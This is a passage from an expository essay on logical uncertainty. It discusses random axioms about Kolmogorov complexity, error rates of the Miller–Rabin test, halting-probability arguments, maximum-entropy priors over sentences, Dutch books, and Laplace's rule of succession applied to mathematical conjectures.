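The proof for a single draw is short. Take 1,000 coin tosses, the axiom that the resulting string has complexity at least 980, and a budget of 2^−20. Call a string helpful if φ follows from PA plus the axiom for that string, and suppose that more than 2^980 strings are helpful.

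- For each helpful string x, PA proves that if C(x) is at least 980, then φ is true.
- There are finitely many helpful strings, so PA can combine these proofs into one: if any helpful string has complexity at least 980, then φ is true.
- PA also proves the counting bound, by which fewer than 2^980 strings have complexity below 980. The helpful strings are too numerous for all of them to be among those, so at least one has complexity at least 980.

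PA therefore proves φ without identifying the complex string. For several draws, we apply the same reasoning to each draw in turn, from the last to the first.

If PA is consistent, then by Gödel's theorem it does not prove its own consistency, so this method has probability at most ε of proving it. For a reasoner that tolerates a one in a million risk of error, that chance is at most one in a million. The same upper limit applies to false statements, so the method gives an unprovable truth no better guarantee than a falsehood. Facts about random strings do not help with a given unprovable statement, however many strings one draws within the budget.

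### The few strings that would help

Some true axioms of this form are very powerful. Let r be the first n-bit string, in dictionary order, whose complexity is at least n. Bienvenu and colleagues prove that the single axiom "C(r) ≥ n" lets PA prove every true universal statement for which the program that searches for a counterexample is slightly shorter than n bits.

The axiom lets PA prove whether any program slightly shorter than n bits stops. Every n-bit string before r has a program shorter than n bits, so if we run all such programs in parallel, those strings will all have appeared after some finite number of steps, B. Suppose a program slightly shorter than n bits stops after more than B steps. If we ran all the programs for that long, every string before r would appear, and r would be the first n-bit string still missing. That would describe r in fewer than n bits, which contradicts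 the axiom. So a program of this length either stops within B steps or never stops, and PA can prove which from its first B steps.

One such axiom, for a suitable n, would prove Goldbach's conjecture if it is true. Another would prove PA's consistency claim, which is also a universal statement. But if the search program has 10,000 bits, n must be somewhat larger, and the chance of tossing the right string is less than 1 in 2^10,000. A reasoner who did toss it also couldn't recognise it.

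Adding all true lower bounds on complexity to PA would therefore give a theory that proves every true universal statement. Lower bounds of only half each string's true complexity would also be enough, as long as every string has one.

By contrast, axioms about the complexity of nearly all strings may not help, even taken together. Bienvenu and colleagues show this for any statement that PA does not prove, such as the claim that PA is consistent. For every length n, one can select all but about a millionth of the n-bit strings and add the true axiom that each has complexity at least n − 20, and the statement remains unprovable. The strings whose axioms would make the statement provable are among the few left out.

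These powerful axioms become much weaker when their complexity bounds are loosened. If we know only that the complexity of each r is at least n minus a large enough multiple of log n, the axioms no longer prove every true universal statement, even though this bound is close to the true complexity of a well-chosen r.

### Shorter proofs

Conservation concerns what PA can prove in principle, but a bounded reasoner also cares about the length of a proof. In the example with 1,000 tosses, the ordinary proof combines more than 2^980 proofs, one for each helpful string, while the random procedure uses only one of them. For a statement that PA can prove, a random axiom might therefore shorten the proof enough for a bounded reasoner to find it.

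Bienvenu and colleagues give evidence that this advantage is real. They show that if every random procedure could be turned into an ordinary proof only polynomially longer, the classes NP and PSPACE would be equal. NP contains the problems for which every "yes" answer has a short certificate that a computer can check quickly. PSPACE contains the problems that a computer can solve with a modest amount of memory, however long it takes. Most computer scientists believe that PSPACE is larger.

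The argument uses formulas such as "for every value of x there is a value of y such that …", where each variable is either true or false. Deciding whether such formulas are true is as hard as any problem in PSPACE. A known method reduces the truth of a formula to a series of claims that two polynomials are the same, in arithmetic modulo a large prime q. Two different polynomials of degree d agree on at most d of the q possible inputs. So a reasoner can draw an input r at random and add the axiom "if these polynomials agree at r, they are the same", which has a probability of at most d/q of being false. For degree 20 and a prime near a million, that is about 1 in 50,000.

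With a modest number of such draws, every true formula gets a short random proof. If each formula also had an equally short ordinary proof, that proof would be the kind of certificate that NP requires.

### Testing whether a number is prime

Cryptographic software needs large prime numbers. A polynomial-time method for determining with certainty whether a number is prime has existed since the early 2000s, but *From Worst to Average Case to Incremental Search Bounds* (Einsele and Wunder, 2024) reports that it is too slow for everyday use. To save computing time, programmers usually use a randomized test with a small chance of error, most often the Miller–Rabin test.

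To test an odd number N, the program halves N − 1 until it reaches an odd number d. It picks a random base b between 1 and N − 1 and finds the remainder when b^d is divided by N. It then squares this remainder repeatedly, each time keeping only the remainder on division by N, and stops one step before the exponent reaches N − 1. N passes if the first remainder is 1 or any of the remainders is N − 1. A prime passes for every base.

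For N = 221, which is 13 × 17, N − 1 is 220, or 4 × 55, so d is 55. With base 2, the first remainder is 128, and squaring it gives a remainder of 30. Neither is 220, so 221 is composite, though the test does not produce either of its factors. With base 21, the remainders are 200 and then 220, so 221 passes. It passes for only six of the 220 possible bases: 1, 21, 47, 174, 200 and 220.

Michael Rabin and Louis Monier independently proved in 1980 that an odd composite number passes for at most a quarter of the bases, as *Average Case Error Estimates of the Strong Lucas Test* (2023) recounts. If the program draws ten bases independently, such a number passes all ten rounds with probability at most 4^−10, slightly less than one in a million. We can treat the statement "if N passes with these ten bases, N is prime" as a random axiom that has at most this probability of being false.

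A composite number has less than a one in a million chance (at most 4^−10) of passing ten rounds. The user wants the probability that a number which has passed is composite, which can exceed that bound because it also depends on how common primes are. Only about 1 in 347 odd numbers of 1,000 bits is prime, so 347 million of them drawn at random contain about 1 million primes, all of which pass. At most about 330 of the other 346 million also pass. The probability that a number which passed is composite is therefore at most about 330 in a million, or 1 in 3,000.

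Einsele and Wunder make the same point about the strong Lucas test, a similar method in which a composite number passes a round with probability at most 4/15 once the program has screened out certain exceptions. By Bayes' theorem, the probability that a number is composite after t passes is at most (4/15)^t divided by the proportion of primes, a bound that may be much larger than (4/15)^t. They prove that for random numbers this probability is still at most (4/15)^t, because most composite numbers pass far less often than the worst ones. Their proof adapts another mathematician's method for Miller–Rabin.

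The 1 in 3,000 figure is also an overestimate, because it is calculated as if every composite number passed for a quarter of the bases. The number 221, for example, passes for fewer than 3% of them. Ivan Damgård, Peter Landrock and Carl Pomerance took account of how rarely most composites pass, and their results imply that a random odd 500-bit number that has passed just one round has a tiny chance of being composite.

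These better figures apply only when the number is random. In some cryptographic protocols an adversary may supply the number, and could choose a composite that passes unusually often. The limit of a quarter per round still holds, because it requires only that the bases be chosen at random. But to turn that limit into a probability that the number is prime, the user needs a prior probability, and no theorem provides one for a number that an adversary picked.

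Each further round that the number passes reduces the odds that it is composite by at least a factor of four. If someone initially thinks a number is a billion times more likely to be composite than prime, and it then passes 25 rounds, the probability that it is composite falls below one in a million. The choice of prior then hardly matters unless it is extreme.

A rival method, the Baillie–PSW test, combines a Miller–Rabin round with a Lucas round, and software usually runs it with fixed rather than random choices. No composite number below 2^64 passes, and nobody has found a larger one that does. Despite this record, the test has no error rate for a given number when its choices are fixed, because there is no random draw to which a rate could apply. Pomerance gave a heuristic argument that infinitely many composite numbers pass.

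### Programs that have run for a long time

A universal statement such as Goldbach's conjecture is true exactly if the program that searches for a counterexample runs forever. If most programs that have run for a very long time never stop, the conjecture might seem probable once its search has run that long.

In *Most Programs Stop Quickly or Never Halt*, Calude and Stay study the probability that a program still running at time T will eventually stop. They treat all N-bit programs as equally likely and postulate a computable probability distribution over running times. Since the probabilities in this distribution add up to 1, those for running times beyond a sufficiently late T add up to less than 2^−k, and we can compute such a T from the distribution. They conclude from this that a program still running at T has a probability below 2^−k of ever stopping.

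This conclusion depends almost entirely on the postulated distribution, because the argument uses no fact about how programs behave, only that the distribution gives little probability to late times. With one of the distributions that Calude and Stay propose, T is k plus a constant that depends on the machine, however long the program is. For a risk of one in a million, k is 20. On a machine with a small constant, a search for a counterexample to Goldbach's conjecture would reach this threshold after testing at most a few even numbers, which is weak evidence for the conjecture.

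They also prove a result that assumes nothing about running times. If an N-bit program stops at time t, we can describe t in about N bits by giving the program with an instruction to count its steps. A very late stopping time must therefore have a much shorter description than most numbers of its size, and by a counting bound such numbers are rare. Their rarity does not make a program unlikely to stop, because a program stops at most once, and a single possible stopping time among many would be enough.

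Calude and Stay acknowledge serious difficulties in applying their results to conjectures. On one natural machine, the program that tests Goldbach's conjecture is 3,484 bits long and the one that tests the Riemann hypothesis is 7,780. The threshold in their second result grows as 2^(2N) for an N-bit program, so for Goldbach's conjecture it exceeds 2^6,968 steps. The threshold also depends on the choice of machine. Someone could design a machine on which a one-bit program tests the Riemann hypothesis, which would make the threshold very low.

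One can also count only programs and leave running times out of the probability. Bienvenu, Desfontaines and Shen (2015), in *Generic algorithms for halting problem and optimal machines revisited*, do this for machines whose shortest programs are at most a constant longer than those of any other machine. They prove that every method of guessing which programs stop, even one that uses random numbers, is wrong about a fraction of programs that does not shrink to zero as longer programs are included.

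The proof again relies on Kolmogorov complexity. Suppose a method is wrong about only a fraction 2^−d of the programs of up to n bits. Its guesses give an estimate of how many of these programs stop, and correcting the estimate takes about n − d bits. But the exact number has a complexity of about n, because anyone who knows it can run all the programs until that many have stopped, conclude that the rest never will, and print a string that none of them prints. About n − d bits would then describe a number of complexity about n, so d must stay below some limit.

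One simple method is to run each program up to a computable time limit and guess that any program still running will never stop. By this theorem, whatever the limit is, some fixed fraction of the programs in every sufficiently long list will stop only after it. So "most programs stop quickly or never halt" is true under a distribution that makes late times improbable, but it does not mean that the fraction of exceptions falls to zero when we count programs alone. The theorem does not establish how large that fraction is, and on some machines it could be very small.

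Whether a simple method can classify nearly all programs correctly depends on the machine. It can on a Turing machine whose tape has an end, because most programs quickly run off that end. Bienvenu, Desfontaines and Shen describe the question as open for a tape that is infinite in both directions.

Direct counting works for very short programs. In *Computing A Glimpse of Randomness*, Calude, Dinneen and Shu (2002) ran every program of up to 84 bits on a particular machine for 100 instructions, and proved that the ones still running would never stop. A program drawn at random from this collection and still running after 100 instructions therefore has no chance of stopping. This is an actual frequency, but 84 bits is far too short for a test of Goldbach's conjecture, which takes 3,484 bits on the machine that Calude and Stay mention. Even a reliable frequency for 3,484-bit programs would apply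 only to a program drawn at random from them, and mathematicians did not find Goldbach's conjecture by drawing programs at random.

### From a random draw to a given fact

Suppose someone writes down RH and tosses a fair coin to decide whether to put "it is false that" in front of it. Exactly one of the two possible sentences is true, so the resulting sentence is true with probability 50%. Everyone can accept this exact result, including people who are almost certain of RH. But if the coin leaves the sentence unchanged, the result gives no reason to assign RH a probability of 50%. A 50% default for statements that one can neither prove nor refute needs a different argument.

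The same step can go badly wrong for complexity, as the bits of pi show. The first million look like coin tosses, and counting the ones, or the pairs and triples of bits, reveals no obvious pattern. If we treated them as a random string, we would be more than 99.9999% certain that their complexity is at least 999,980. But a short program prints them, so their complexity is tiny. The counting theorem is still true, because almost all million-bit strings are complex, but this string came from the definition of pi and not from a random choice.

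Even a string produced by coin tosses raises a similar problem once someone looks at it. If a million tosses appear to reproduce the first million bits of pi, the observer should conclude that the string has low complexity. The one-in-a-million error rate applied before the observer saw the string. That rate remains reasonable afterwards only if the observer has noticed nothing about the string that bears on its complexity.

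The statistician L. J. Savage posed the underlying difficulty as a challenge to the theory of subjective probability: how can someone represent uncertainty so that they can learn just by thinking or computing? Seidenfeld, Schervish and Kadane (2019), in *Rates of Incoherence and IP Theory (again!)*, discuss a reply based on I. J. Good's "Statistician's Stooge", an assistant who deliberately withholds some information from the statistician.

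To apply the device to pi, the assistant could pick one of the first trillion decimal places at random and, without revealing the place, ask the statistician for the probability that its digit is a 7. The digit is then a random variable for the statistician, and the known counts imply a probability close to 10%. This probability is coherent even for someone who is certain of PA. But the original question was about a particular place. If the assistant reveals that the place is number 13, a statistician who remembers that pi begins 3.1415926535897 knows that the digit is a 7. A logically omniscient statistician would assign a probability of 0 or 1 whichever place was revealed.

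Seidenfeld and colleagues object that the reply violates the principle of total evidence, which requires people to base their probabilities on everything they know. The statistician who is asked about place 10^100 knows which place it is, and can answer 10% only by ignoring that knowledge. They suggest using a measure of incoherence as a guide instead, based roughly on how much an opponent could be sure of winning, relative to the stakes, from bets at the reasoner's odds. If the 10^100th digit is an 8, then paying 10 cents for a ticket that pays a dollar if the digit is a 7 is a sure loss of 10 cents, though neither side may know it. This approach keeps the question about the fixed digit, but it requires admitting that 10% is not a coherent answer.

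The principle of total evidence is less damaging for a bounded reasoner than for a coherent one. Someone who cannot compute the 10^100th digit of pi gains nothing from knowing its place. But a reasoner can't ignore evidence that is easy to use. The pupil can't stay at 14% for 221 by imagining a random draw, because 221 is plainly odd. A reasoner can treat a fixed fact as a random draw only if it judges that nothing it knows and can use distinguishes this case from the others in the set. That judgement seems right for the 10^100th digit of pi, but no counting theorem establishes it.

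## Default probabilities where proof search stops

A reasoner that runs out of time before proving or refuting a statement may still have to act on it. The simplest rule is to assign the statement a probability of 50%.

### Starting at 50%

When a fair coin flip determines whether a sentence is negated, the result is true half the time. This reasoning does not apply to a sentence that someone gives the reasoner without a coin flip, so the default probability needs a different justification there.

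The reader who proposed it, in the discussion under *Where does uncertainty come from*, argued that about as many statements of any given form are false as true. This is right for all sentences of arithmetic taken together, since each can be paired with its negation and exactly one of the two is true. But it is wrong for many particular forms. One such form adds two numbers below 1,000 and gives any number below 2,000 as the answer, as in "412 + 377 = 1,205". Each sum has only one correct answer, so 1 in 2,000 of these sentences is true. Putting "it is false that" in front of each sentence makes 1,999 in 2,000 true.

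The reader proposed adjusting the 50% for a sentence's form and for the circumstances in which one found it. A sentence in a textbook, for example, is usually true. But without the algorithm the commenter had asked for, we don't know which features matter, how much they matter, or what to do when two of them conflict. The reader replied that they didn't expect any simple trick and didn't think assigning probabilities to logical statements was very useful.

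The thread also contains a much better case for 50%. A pseudorandom generator is a program that turns a short random seed into a long string of bits. If the generator is good, no feasible computation can tell its output from coin tosses. Enough of the string may contain all the information needed to work out the seed, in which case a logically omniscient reasoner would predict the next bit with near certainty. But nobody with limited time can do noticeably better than 50%. This guarantee depends on unproved assumptions about which problems are hard to compute, and on the seed being random.

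The 50% default fails when we apply it to several sentences about the 10^100th digit of pi. A reasoner that gives 50% to each of the ten sentences "the digit is a 0", "the digit is a 1" and so on should be willing to pay 50 cents for a ticket that pays a dollar if the digit is a 0, and the same for each of the others. It would spend $5 on ten tickets and get back $1. The reasoner could easily have proved that only one ticket can pay, so the default should take account of such facts.

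### Deducing what time allows

*Logical uncertainty, kind of. A proposal, at least*, a post on LessWrong, describes a way to do this. Its example is a robot that has ten seconds to name the last digit of the trillionth prime and gets a cookie if it is right. The robot can't compute the answer in that time, but guessing is better than saying nothing.

The proposal limits the step that leads to logical omniscience, translating "A implies B" into the equation P(A and B) = P(A). The robot keeps all the laws of probability but may translate implications only while it has time left, or only within a fixed number of steps from the axioms. When it stops, it has a small pool of theorems and treats every other sentence as just a string of symbols.

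The robot then chooses the assignment with maximum entropy among those that agree with its pool of theorems. The entropy of an assignment is the sum of −p log p over all combinations of truth values for the listed sentences, where p is the probability of each combination. Entropy is greatest when the probabilities are as even as the constraints allow. If the theorems only rule out combinations, the robot gives equal probability to all that remain.

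Ten sentences, each giving a different value for the digit of pi, have 1,024 combinations of true and false. If the robot knows nothing about how the sentences are related, each gets probability 1/2 because it is true in half of the combinations. If the robot proves that at least one sentence is true, it rules out one combination, and each sentence's probability becomes 512/1,023. If it then proves that no two can be true together, only ten combinations remain, each with one true sentence, so each sentence gets 1/10.

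The robot starts in the same way with the last digit of the trillionth prime, but it can go further. A prime of that size cannot be even or divisible by 5, so only 1, 3, 7 and 9 remain, with probability 1/4 each. The trillionth prime is 29,996,224,275,833, so the correct digit is 3. The probability of the right answer falls from 1/2 to 1/10 and then rises to 1/4. But the total squared penalty over all ten sentences falls from 2.5 to 0.9 and then to 0.75, because the robot also stops giving each of the nine wrong answers a probability of 1/2.

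More deduction does not always lower this total. The post works through a smaller example in which the robot learns, one step at a time, that exactly one of three sentences A, B and C is true:

| Proved so far | Combinations left | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| nothing | 8 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| at least one is true | 7 | 4/7 | 4/7 | 4/7 |
| A and B are not both true | 5 | 2/5 | 2/5 | 3/5 |
| A and C are not both true | 4 | 1/4 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
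| B and C are not both true | 3 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 |

If A is the true one, the total penalty starts at 0.75, rises to 1.06 by the fourth row and ends at 0.67. A robot that ran out of time one step early would therefore have a larger penalty than if it had never started. However, a true theorem rules out only false combinations, so the probability of the real combination never falls. In the table it rises at every step, from 1/8 to 1/3.

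The last step changes the probability of A from 1/4 to 1/3 even though it doesn't mention A. So the robot can't update only the probabilities of sentences that a new theorem mentions. It has to keep track of everything each sentence has become connected to, directly or indirectly.

The post also explains how the robot can act on these probabilities. The robot only cares about cookies, so it needs the probability that each guess will earn one. It doesn't need to decide how much it would like a world in which the trillionth prime ends in a 1, which would make little sense because there is no such world.

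*A Limited But Better Than Nothing Way To Assign Probabilities to Statements*, another LessWrong post, has the robot's builder choose the facts instead of a proof search. To judge whether a number n is prime, the robot would be given a few consequences of the axioms of arithmetic, but not the axioms themselves. One is the prime number theorem, which implies that about 1 in log n of the numbers near n are prime, where log is the natural logarithm. For 442,537 this gives a probability of 7.7%. Another is that half of all numbers are odd but nearly all primes are odd. Once the robot notices that 442,537 is odd, this fact raises the probability to 15%.

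This is the same reasoning the pupil used about 221, and it is useful for the same reason. In a timed game of picking out the primes from a list of large numbers, a robot with a few good facts would beat one that tested every number thoroughly. But the author admits to not having derived the probability 1/log n from maximum entropy, and it can't be exactly right, because it is greater than 1 for n = 2.

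The author had also assumed that the method could never make a reasoner certain of something false. This is correct for a finite list of sentences and true theorems, because the actual combination of truth values always keeps some probability. When the list is infinite, however, many small chances that an equation has a solution can add up to certainty that it has one. The author noticed this problem in a probabilistic model of the numbers described by Terence Tao, where x³ + y³ = z³ has infinitely many solutions in positive whole numbers, although it actually has none.

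### How the list of sentences changes the answer

The 1/10 for each digit of pi seems right, but we got it by listing ten sentences that treat all the digits alike. Suppose the list instead consists of "the digit is a 7", "the digit is odd", "the digit is prime" and "the digit is above 6", and the reasoner proves every logical relation among them. Seven of the sixteen combinations of truth values remain possible. Only one of the seven makes the first sentence true, so a 7 gets 1/7, and four make the second true, so an odd digit gets 4/7.

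Adding the ten digit sentences to the list would restore 1/10 and 1/2, but maximum entropy gives no reason to prefer the longer list. We prefer it because about a tenth of the computed digits are 7s, and the method never used that evidence.

This problem is worse for universal statements. Let U be Goldbach's conjecture, and let the list contain U and its claims about ten large even numbers that nobody has checked. Because U implies all ten cases, its probability is 1/1,025, like that of A in the earlier example of ten implied statements. In one of the other 1,024 combinations, all ten cases hold but U is false, since a counterexample could lie elsewhere. If the reasoner checks the ten cases and they all hold, two combinations remain and the probability of U rises to 1/2, the same as if the ten cases had never been on the list.

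The result therefore depends on which implications the reasoner looks for first. A program will end up assigning U a low probability if it searches for consequences of U and a high probability if it searches for statements that imply U, even if it has learned nothing about whether U is true.

The method also ignores the structure inside a sentence, because maximum entropy works only with "and", "or" and "not" between whole sentences. "Some number equals 2" is obviously true and "some number equals both 2 and 3" is obviously false, but neither is built from shorter sentences in that way, so both get a probability of 50% unless the proof search reaches them. Even if the reasoner first took a few steps of full logical reasoning, there would always be sentences that needed slightly more steps.

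Even the part that involves only "and", "or" and "not" is hard to compute. According to the discussion under the second post, a reasoner that obeys these laws must solve every 3-SAT problem. The problem is to determine whether any combination of true and false satisfies a list of conditions of the form "at least one of these three is true", where some of the three may be negations. No known method solves all such problems in reasonable time. Maximum entropy requires even more, because the reasoner has to know how many combinations remain, not just whether any do. So the robot no longer has to be omniscient about arithmetic, but it still has to be omniscient about combinations, which is feasible for ten sentences but not for a thousand.

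### Other ways to relax consistency

An older, philosophical version of the idea appears in Hacking's *Slightly more realistic personal probability* (2012; first published in 1967), which starts from Savage's problem about betting on a remote digit of pi. To comply fully with the theory of personal probability, the bettor would have to compute the digit, even if that cost more than the prize. Hacking's remedy is to count only the implications a person has recognized, so anything the person has not ruled out is possible for them.

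Whether this breaks the rules of rational belief depends on how we state the rules. The physicist Edwin Jaynes, whose account of probability both LessWrong posts use, required a reasoner to assign the same probability in equivalent states of knowledge. If that means logically equivalent statements must always get the same probability, the reasoner has to be logically omniscient. But someone can know that x = 298 + 587 without knowing that x = 885, and these seem to be different states of knowledge. A participant in the discussion of the second post eventually accepted this reading and concluded that logical uncertainty violates none of Jaynes's requirements.

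Elga and Rayo (2021), in *Fragmentation and logical omniscience*, model a single mind as several sets of probabilities, each of which applies under a different condition of choice. They require each set to respect the logical facts that are obvious to the person at the time, and new facts become obvious as the person's attention shifts. This describes well how the pupil could know that 13 × 17 = 221 when asked to multiply, yet be unsure when asked whether 221 is prime. It gives less guidance on what probability the pupil should assign to 221 being prime in the meantime.

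In a 2014 report announced by MIRI, Christiano suggests a tractable algorithm for assigning probabilities to sentences of first-order logic, the standard logic of "for every" and "there is", and for updating those probabilities on observations. According to the abstract, the main difficulty is relaxing logical consistency enough for a bounded reasoner while keeping useful inferences and correct updating.

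Such a relaxation can save a lot of time. A full table for fifty sentences has about 10^15 rows. If we require the probabilities to fit together only for each pair of sentences, we need just 4,900 numbers, four for each of the 1,225 pairs. But checking pairs can miss a contradiction. Suppose someone claims that exactly one of A and B is true, exactly one of B and C, and exactly one of A and C. Giving each sentence a probability of 50% satisfies every pair, but the three claims can't all be true, because at least two of the three sentences must be both true or both false.

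Another approach excludes only contradictions up to a fixed size. Benja Fallenstein, a contributor to LessWrong, proposed a formalism of this kind, and *Intelligence Metrics with Naturalized Induction using UDT* restates it for formal systems in general. Roughly, we label each sentence true or false by tossing a fair coin, and discard every assignment of labels that leads to a contradiction within the size limit. The probability of a sentence is the fraction of the remaining assignments in which it is true. Some of these assignments are impossible, but no proof within the size limit shows this.

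*Notes on logical priors from the MIRI workshop* suggests thinking of a logical prior as a distribution over inconsistent theories that an agent's creators did not yet know were inconsistent. It credits Fallenstein and Christiano with an early construction. Its author wanted the prior for decisions in which an agent should act on what its creators believed before anyone had computed a particular digit of pi.

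If the reasoner counts every contradiction whose proof is below a size limit, its probabilities no longer depend on which proofs it finds first. But checking all the short proofs takes far longer than following one line of search, and which proofs fall under the limit depends on how we write them down. As the limit grows, a sentence that PA can prove eventually gets probability 1. The probability of an undecidable sentence is a ratio of two quantities that both shrink to zero, and new contradictions might keep changing it forever. Demski's prior avoids this problem by checking each sentence for consistency as it comes up.

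Two papers by the computer scientist Daniel Huang deal with how to analyze the content of statements with quantifiers, the phrases "for every" and "there is". *On Learning to Prove* (Huang 2019) assigns probabilities to the possibilities in a theory by the logician Jaakko Hintikka. The theory describes these possibilities by listing kinds of individuals and specifying which kinds exist, rather than by listing the individuals themselves, of which there may be infinitely many.

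If the only property in the language is being black, there are two kinds of individual and so four possibilities: both kinds exist, only black things exist, only non-black things exist, or nothing exists. "Everything is black" is true in two of them. "Something is both black and not black" is true in none, so it gets probability 0 without any search for a proof. With maximum entropy over whole sentences, that sentence would start at 50%.

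For sentences with several nested quantifiers, a possibility must also specify how individuals relate to one another. "Every individual has a smaller one" has two nested quantifiers and one relation. Under the counting rule in *Elementary Logic in Linear Space* (Huang 2020), such sentences require 2^512 possibilities, more than 10^154. The number grows so fast with each further quantifier that Huang calls the first paper's analysis a thought experiment and suggests treating some combinations of properties as indistinguishable to keep the lists manageable.

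Many of these possibilities are contradictory, and no program can always tell which. Huang lets the reasoner give them positive probability until it has refuted them. Two logically equivalent sentences can therefore have different probabilities. We want this here because giving them equal probabilities would require a theorem prover. The second paper represents each possibility as a separate direction in a space. A sentence is then a combination of directions, and sentences that share no possibilities are at right angles.

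Both constructions still depend on the choice of a list. With one property and equal weights, "everything is black" gets 1/2. Adding two unrelated properties gives eight kinds of individual, four of which are not black. Everything is black only if none of those four kinds exists, so the same sentence now gets 1/16. Huang proposes learning better weights by having a program play a game about which possibilities are consistent, but the first paper does not build or test such a program.

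### When a better-informed bettor profits

A reasoner that bets at any of these relaxed probabilities can lose money to someone who has proved more. Suppose A implies B, but the reasoner does not know this and treats the two as independent, each with probability 1/2. It will sell for 50 cents a ticket that pays a dollar if A is false, and for 25 cents a ticket that pays a dollar if A and B are both true. Since B is true whenever A is, exactly one of the tickets will pay, so the reasoner takes in 75 cents and pays out a dollar.

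A set of bets that loses whatever happens is called a Dutch book, and philosophers often treat being open to one as a sign of irrational beliefs. But the reasoner could lose the same 25 cents on the same two bets because of an ordinary fact. Suppose A does not imply B, but the opponent has looked inside a box and knows that B is true if A is. Nobody would call the reasoner irrational for losing because it had not seen inside the box.

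Defenders of the Dutch book argument can reply that the two losses differ in kind, because the contents of the box could have been different, whereas A implies B in every possible world. They can add that the reasoner already had everything it needed to discover the implication. For a bounded reasoner, though, this second point weakens as the proof gets longer, since looking inside a box is easier than finding a proof of 10^100 steps.

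On Hacking's view, we should ask whether the bets lose in every case the reasoner has not ruled out. They don't, because the reasoner still allows that A is true and B false, and in that case neither ticket would pay and it would keep the 75 cents. This seems the right way to judge a single bet, but it would excuse too much if we ignored how easily the reasoner could have ruled a case out. The reasoner who paid $5 for ten tickets on a digit had not ruled out that several digits could be correct at once, but that loss still counts against it because it could have seen in seconds that only one ticket can pay. Paying 10 cents for a ticket on a 7 is different, since only someone who had computed the digit could know that the ticket is worthless.

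In the thread under *Where does uncertainty come from*, one participant suggested that a person's probability for a mathematical statement is given by the most extreme odds they would accept in a bet on it. Another replied that those odds depend on the size of the bet, because people are averse to risk. The usual remedy is to measure the stakes by how much the person values them, which requires their preferences to satisfy the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms, standard conditions for consistent choice under risk. The second participant doubted that preferences about logically uncertain bets satisfy these axioms. This doubt is reasonable because a person may change their mind about such a bet after a minute's thought, without learning anything about the world.

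### Whether there are mathematical worlds to be uncertain between

The statistician Cosma Shalizi argues in *Bayesianism in Math* (2021) that probabilities for conjectures don't make mathematical sense. In the standard theory, which Andrei Kolmogorov laid down in 1933, a probability applies to sets of points in some space. For the Riemann hypothesis, the points would have to be something like mathematical worlds, each of which determines whether the hypothesis is true.

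Shalizi distinguishes three cases. If the worlds obey different axioms, it is no surprise that RH is true in some and false in others. If they all obey the same axioms and those axioms prove or refute RH, its probability is 1 or 0. If the axioms leave RH open, its probability can lie in between, but then no new theorem can change it, just as Ramaré's theorem could not change a coherent probability for Goldbach's conjecture.

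As a possible solution, Shalizi considers giving probabilities only to statements that are easy to deduce. We could then try to bound the probability of RH from below by that of a stronger easy statement, and from above by that of a weaker one. But every easy statement has probability 0 or 1, so as long as RH is not easy to settle, we would learn only that its probability is between 0 and 1. He also points out that the sets with probabilities must be closed under "and", "or" and "not", repeated any countable number of times, and concludes that they include everything the axioms imply.

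This argument works if every point must be a structure in which the axioms are true, but the methods above use different points. In limited deduction, a point is a table row that marks each sentence on a list as true or false, and many rows match no mathematical structure. The table for fifty sentences is still an ordinary finite probability space that obeys all of Kolmogorov's laws. RH corresponds to the set of rows that mark it true. A theorem that the reasoner has not yet proved has a probability below 1, so learning it can change the probability of RH.

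Closing the sets under "and", "or" and "not" does not restore omniscience. These operations combine the marks on sentences, but a row can still mark PA's axioms as true and a wrong digit of pi as correct. For an infinite list of sentences, we can use the space of infinite coin-toss sequences in the same way.

So there is a space, but Shalizi is right that it isn't a space of mathematical worlds, and this makes the weights harder to justify. The probabilities for a coin toss describe how often each result comes up, but nobody draws rows from the table, and the row with the wrong digit of pi will never come up. We get the weights by choosing a set of sentences and treating the remaining rows alike.

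Shalizi's further complaint about the weights is harder to answer. To judge how strongly known results support a conjecture, we need the probability that those results would have been true if the conjecture were false, and he calls having to make up this number a crippling problem. For the universal statement U and its ten unchecked cases, the table gives a probability of 1/1,024 that all ten pass if U is false, so ten passes would multiply the odds in favour of U by 1,024. But a mathematician who thinks counterexamples to such statements are usually rare would expect all ten to pass even if U were false, and would learn almost nothing about U from the passes.

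## Updating on checked cases and other evidence

Bayes' rule converts a piece of evidence into a change of probability. It is simplest in terms of odds, the probability that a statement is true divided by the probability that it is false:

new odds = old odds × P(evidence if the statement is true) / P(evidence if it is false).

Statisticians call the fraction on the right the likelihood ratio. A true universal statement passes every check, so the numerator is 1 when the evidence is a run of successful checks. Shalizi objected to having to make up the denominator, and most disputes about numerical evidence in mathematics are about its value.

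### Laplace's rule and a prior for the whole statement

Pierre-Simon Laplace's rule of succession supplies one such number. Corfield (2001), in *Bayesianism in Mathematics*, explains it with a bag that holds an unknown mixture of white and black balls. Someone draws a ball, puts it back and draws again, and at the start treats every proportion of white balls from 0 to 1 as equally likely. If the proportion is x, the chance of n white balls in a row is x^n, and averaging this over all values of x gives 1/(n + 1). After n white balls, the probability that the next m are white too is therefore 1/(n + m + 1) divided by 1/(n + 1), or

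(n + 1)/(n + m + 1).

If a white ball stands for a number that passes a check, then after 1,000 successes the next number passes with a probability of 99.9%. But the probability that the next 1,000 numbers all pass is only 50%, and for the next million it is 0.1%. This probability tends to 0 as the number of further cases grows. A universal statement covers all the remaining numbers, so its probability is 0 however many successes have been observed.

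Someone who treats all proportions as equally likely before the first draw gives each exact proportion, including 100%, a probability of 0, and no evidence can raise that. The philosopher Roger Rosenkrantz, whom Corfield quotes, accepted that instances alone therefore can't support a universal statement. He thought other arguments could, and said he would stake $100 on the twin prime conjecture for a return of $10,000. This is a modest claim, because the bet is worth taking for anyone who gives the conjecture a probability above 1%.

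The usual remedy is to give the universal statement a prior probability p of its own, and to use Laplace's assumption only for the case in which the statement is false. After n successes its probability is

p / (p + (1 − p)/(n + 1)).

For p = 1% and n = 1,000, the probability is 0.01/(0.01 + 0.99/1,001), or about 91%. Someone who starts at 1% reaches 50% after about a hundred successes, and someone who starts at one in a million needs about a million. This prior satisfies the Gaifman condition, so enough successes will bring the probability arbitrarily close to 1.

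The formula does not determine p. Gowers proposes a "no-miracle" principle, under which a surprising mathematical statement is true only if there is a reason for it. He restricts the principle to statements that are natural enough, because one can always invent an artificial statement that fits the known cases. On this view, p is roughly the probability that a reason exists. It is sensible to set p above 0, since mathematicians have found reasons for many universal statements.

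The climb to 91% also depends on two assumptions about the cases. The first is that only the number of successes matters, not which cases passed or in what order. The second is that the cases are independent once the proportion is fixed, so any failures make up a steady share of all numbers and soon turn up. This second assumption excludes statements that have a single counterexample or whose counterexamples become ever rarer.

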